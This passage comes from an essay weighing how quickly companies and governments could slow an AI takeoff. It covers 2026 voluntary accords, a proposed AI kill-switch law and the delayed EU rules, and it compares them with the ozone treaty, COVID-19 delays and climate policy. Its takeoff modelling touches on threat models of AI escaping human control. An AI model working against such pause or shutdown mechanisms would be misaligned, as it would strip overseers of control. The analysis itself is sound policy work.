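Companies and governments have found it much easier to make promises about safety than to agree on a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

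This happened within days, which suggests that the heads of rival companies can make their views known to each other quickly when they want to. But evaluators would mainly help people agree sooner, and wouldn't make anyone slow down afterwards. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, so not every leading company supported even the broad aim.

Governments were also more willing to discuss the dangers of AI than to restrain its development. President Trump and President Xi agreed in late September to share information about them. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. The episode is a fairly clear example of two parties accepting that a danger exists without both being willing to slow down.

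On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies signed it 80 days after the break-in at Hugging Face, but that interval isn't a pure measure of response time because the signatories were also reacting to other incidents and to pressure for regulation.

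Legislation has moved more slowly. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, soon after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. The bill would require AI companies to keep some means of restricting, pausing or switching off their models. In an interview recounted by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it that year. If passed, the bill would shorten the time needed to carry out a future decision to slow AI, but somebody would still have to make that decision.

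Laws can also take effect long after they pass. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the developers of the most powerful models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a law that came into force two weeks after the attack postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay in 2025, before the attack, and the attack didn't prevent it.

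If a takeoff had begun on the day of the break-in and followed the standard model's central values, the pace of progress would have doubled by late April 2027 and risen tenfold by about December 2027, when the first of the postponed European rules takes effect. Those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and education, so they wouldn't slow AI research.

The records of 2026 show that people can respond to an incident without agreeing on what it implies about self-acceleration. Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week postponement in November went a little further than responding to an incident, since Amodei described them as proactive, but they were one company's decision. None of this evidence measures how fast governments could slow AI if they were determined to, because they weren't trying to, and an emergency might make them much faster.

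### Ozone: a treaty before the explanation

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which existing models had not predicted. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others suspected the solar cycle or changes in air circulation.

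Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone loss over Antarctica. Aircraft were still flying through the ozone layer there to test the explanations. Two weeks after the signing, scientists announced preliminary results that strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs, and further work soon made the case conclusive. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had relied on models of what CFCs would do to ozone worldwide and had not discussed Antarctica at all.

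The negotiators therefore did not need to agree on what had caused the hole, the most dramatic sign of the danger. Most accepted that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits in 1986. This agreement about the general danger was enough for them to set limits. Similarly, Mara and Joel might agree to limit automated AI research because it could become dangerous, without agreeing that any particular acceleration was the start of a takeoff.

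The treaty also protected countries from having to act alone. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries had less to gain by refusing to join and taking business from members. Joel would probably find a slowdown on similar terms much easier to accept than Mara's request that he trust her.

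The Montreal Protocol initially required members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs from the middle of 1989 and eventually halve it. Stronger evidence then helped persuade members to phase the chemicals out. The treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, so countries could agree on a first step without settling how far they would go.

However, even this success would have been too slow for many of the takeoffs in the models. The freeze on CFCs came about 50 months after the ozone hole was reported, whereas the standard model, with its central values, goes from full automation to a vertical curve in 19 months. The delay was tolerable because CFCs do their damage over decades.

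CFC producers could also expect to sell replacements, and no country could gain a decisive military advantage by making more CFCs. AI companies have no replacement product that would make a slowdown profitable. A slowdown is easier because only a few companies build the most advanced AI, just as only a few made most CFCs. But an AI company can hide a more efficient algorithm much more easily than a chemical company can hide a factory.

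### COVID-19: what a week was worth

When a danger grows exponentially, even a short delay can greatly increase the harm. In 2020 Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated how many lives the United States might have saved from COVID-19 by restricting contact earlier. They built a model of how the virus spread within and between counties, and fitted it to reported cases, deaths and people's movements between 15 March and 3 May. Then they ran it again with the same fall in transmission starting one or two weeks sooner.

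According to the preprint released that May, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the roughly 65,000 deaths recorded by 3 May (55%), and acting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000 (83%). Deaths would have fallen by a factor of 2.2 in the first case and nearly six in the second, roughly as expected if each six-day delay doubled the number of deaths.

The study doesn't show that the country could have acted sooner. It assumes that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when far fewer of them had seen anyone fall ill. Part of the fall in transmission came from people's own caution, and some of that caution was a response to deaths that earlier action would have prevented. The estimate also counts deaths only up to 3 May, and it leaves out the harm from starting restrictions sooner.

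Agreement that COVID-19 was dangerous was not enough to bring quick action. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the White House did not issue social distancing guidelines until 46 days later. Complete agreement was not necessary for action either. In March, governors closed schools and businesses even though estimates of how deadly the virus was still varied widely.

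Those governors didn't need every other state to join them, because restrictions protected their own residents even if a neighbouring state stayed open. A company that slows down alone gets much less protection, since a rival's takeoff could endanger everyone. Officials also had daily counts of cases and deaths, which were incomplete but didn't depend on a competitor agreeing to share them.

The warning about delay applies to AI better than the numbers do. In the growth model for AI, people who waited nine and a half months before halving research labour would lose about half of the extra time they could have gained. Unlike the virus, a takeoff has no measured growth rate to confirm this calculation.

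### Climate: acting without the number

If people insisted on resolving the main uncertainty in climate policy before acting, they might wait decades. In 1999 David Kelly and Charles Kolstad modelled a planner who watches temperatures to learn the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The planner updates by the same rules as Mara and Joel. Because temperatures also vary naturally from year to year, the planner typically took more than 90 years to learn the climate sensitivity with confidence.

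They also found that cutting emissions slows learning. A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose each year's warming is the unknown sensitivity multiplied by the known strength of the greenhouse effect, *x*, plus natural variation with standard deviation σ. One year of data then adds

x² / σ²

to the precision of the estimate (one divided by its variance). If people halve x, each year provides only a quarter as much information, so they need four times as many years to learn the same amount. A slowdown in AI could hide evidence in the same way.

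In 2007 Andrew Leach found that learning could take centuries if the planner is also unsure how long natural temperature swings last. But in 2015 Kelly and Zhuo Tan found that a planner can rule out the most extreme sensitivities fairly quickly, while remaining unsure about the rest. People watching AI might likewise be able to rule out the fastest takeoffs early. If AI had done all of its own research for a year and the pace hadn't doubled, a returns ratio of 1.9 would look unlikely, because at that ratio the smooth model predicts a doubling after five months. Observers could still be unsure whether the ratio was 1.2 or 0.9.

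Governments agreed to act on climate change before scientists had a precise estimate of how much doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated the warming at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in 2013, and narrowed it to a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. By then governments had signed the climate convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

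They could do so because some action made sense at almost any value in the range. The 1992 convention states that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Negotiators also avoided having to agree on how much each country should cut its emissions, because the Paris Agreement lets each government set its own target.

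Countries agreed in 1992 to act on climate change, yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than they were then. Voluntary targets let countries join climate agreements without settling their differences, but also let them do too little. The voluntary promises that AI companies made in 2026 have the same weakness.

Governments have had decades to correct their slow start on climate change. Cheaper solar power and batteries have made later emissions cuts easier, and a government that does too little in one decade can do more in the next, although some of the damage will be permanent. In an AI takeoff, restrictions would probably be harder to impose later than early on.
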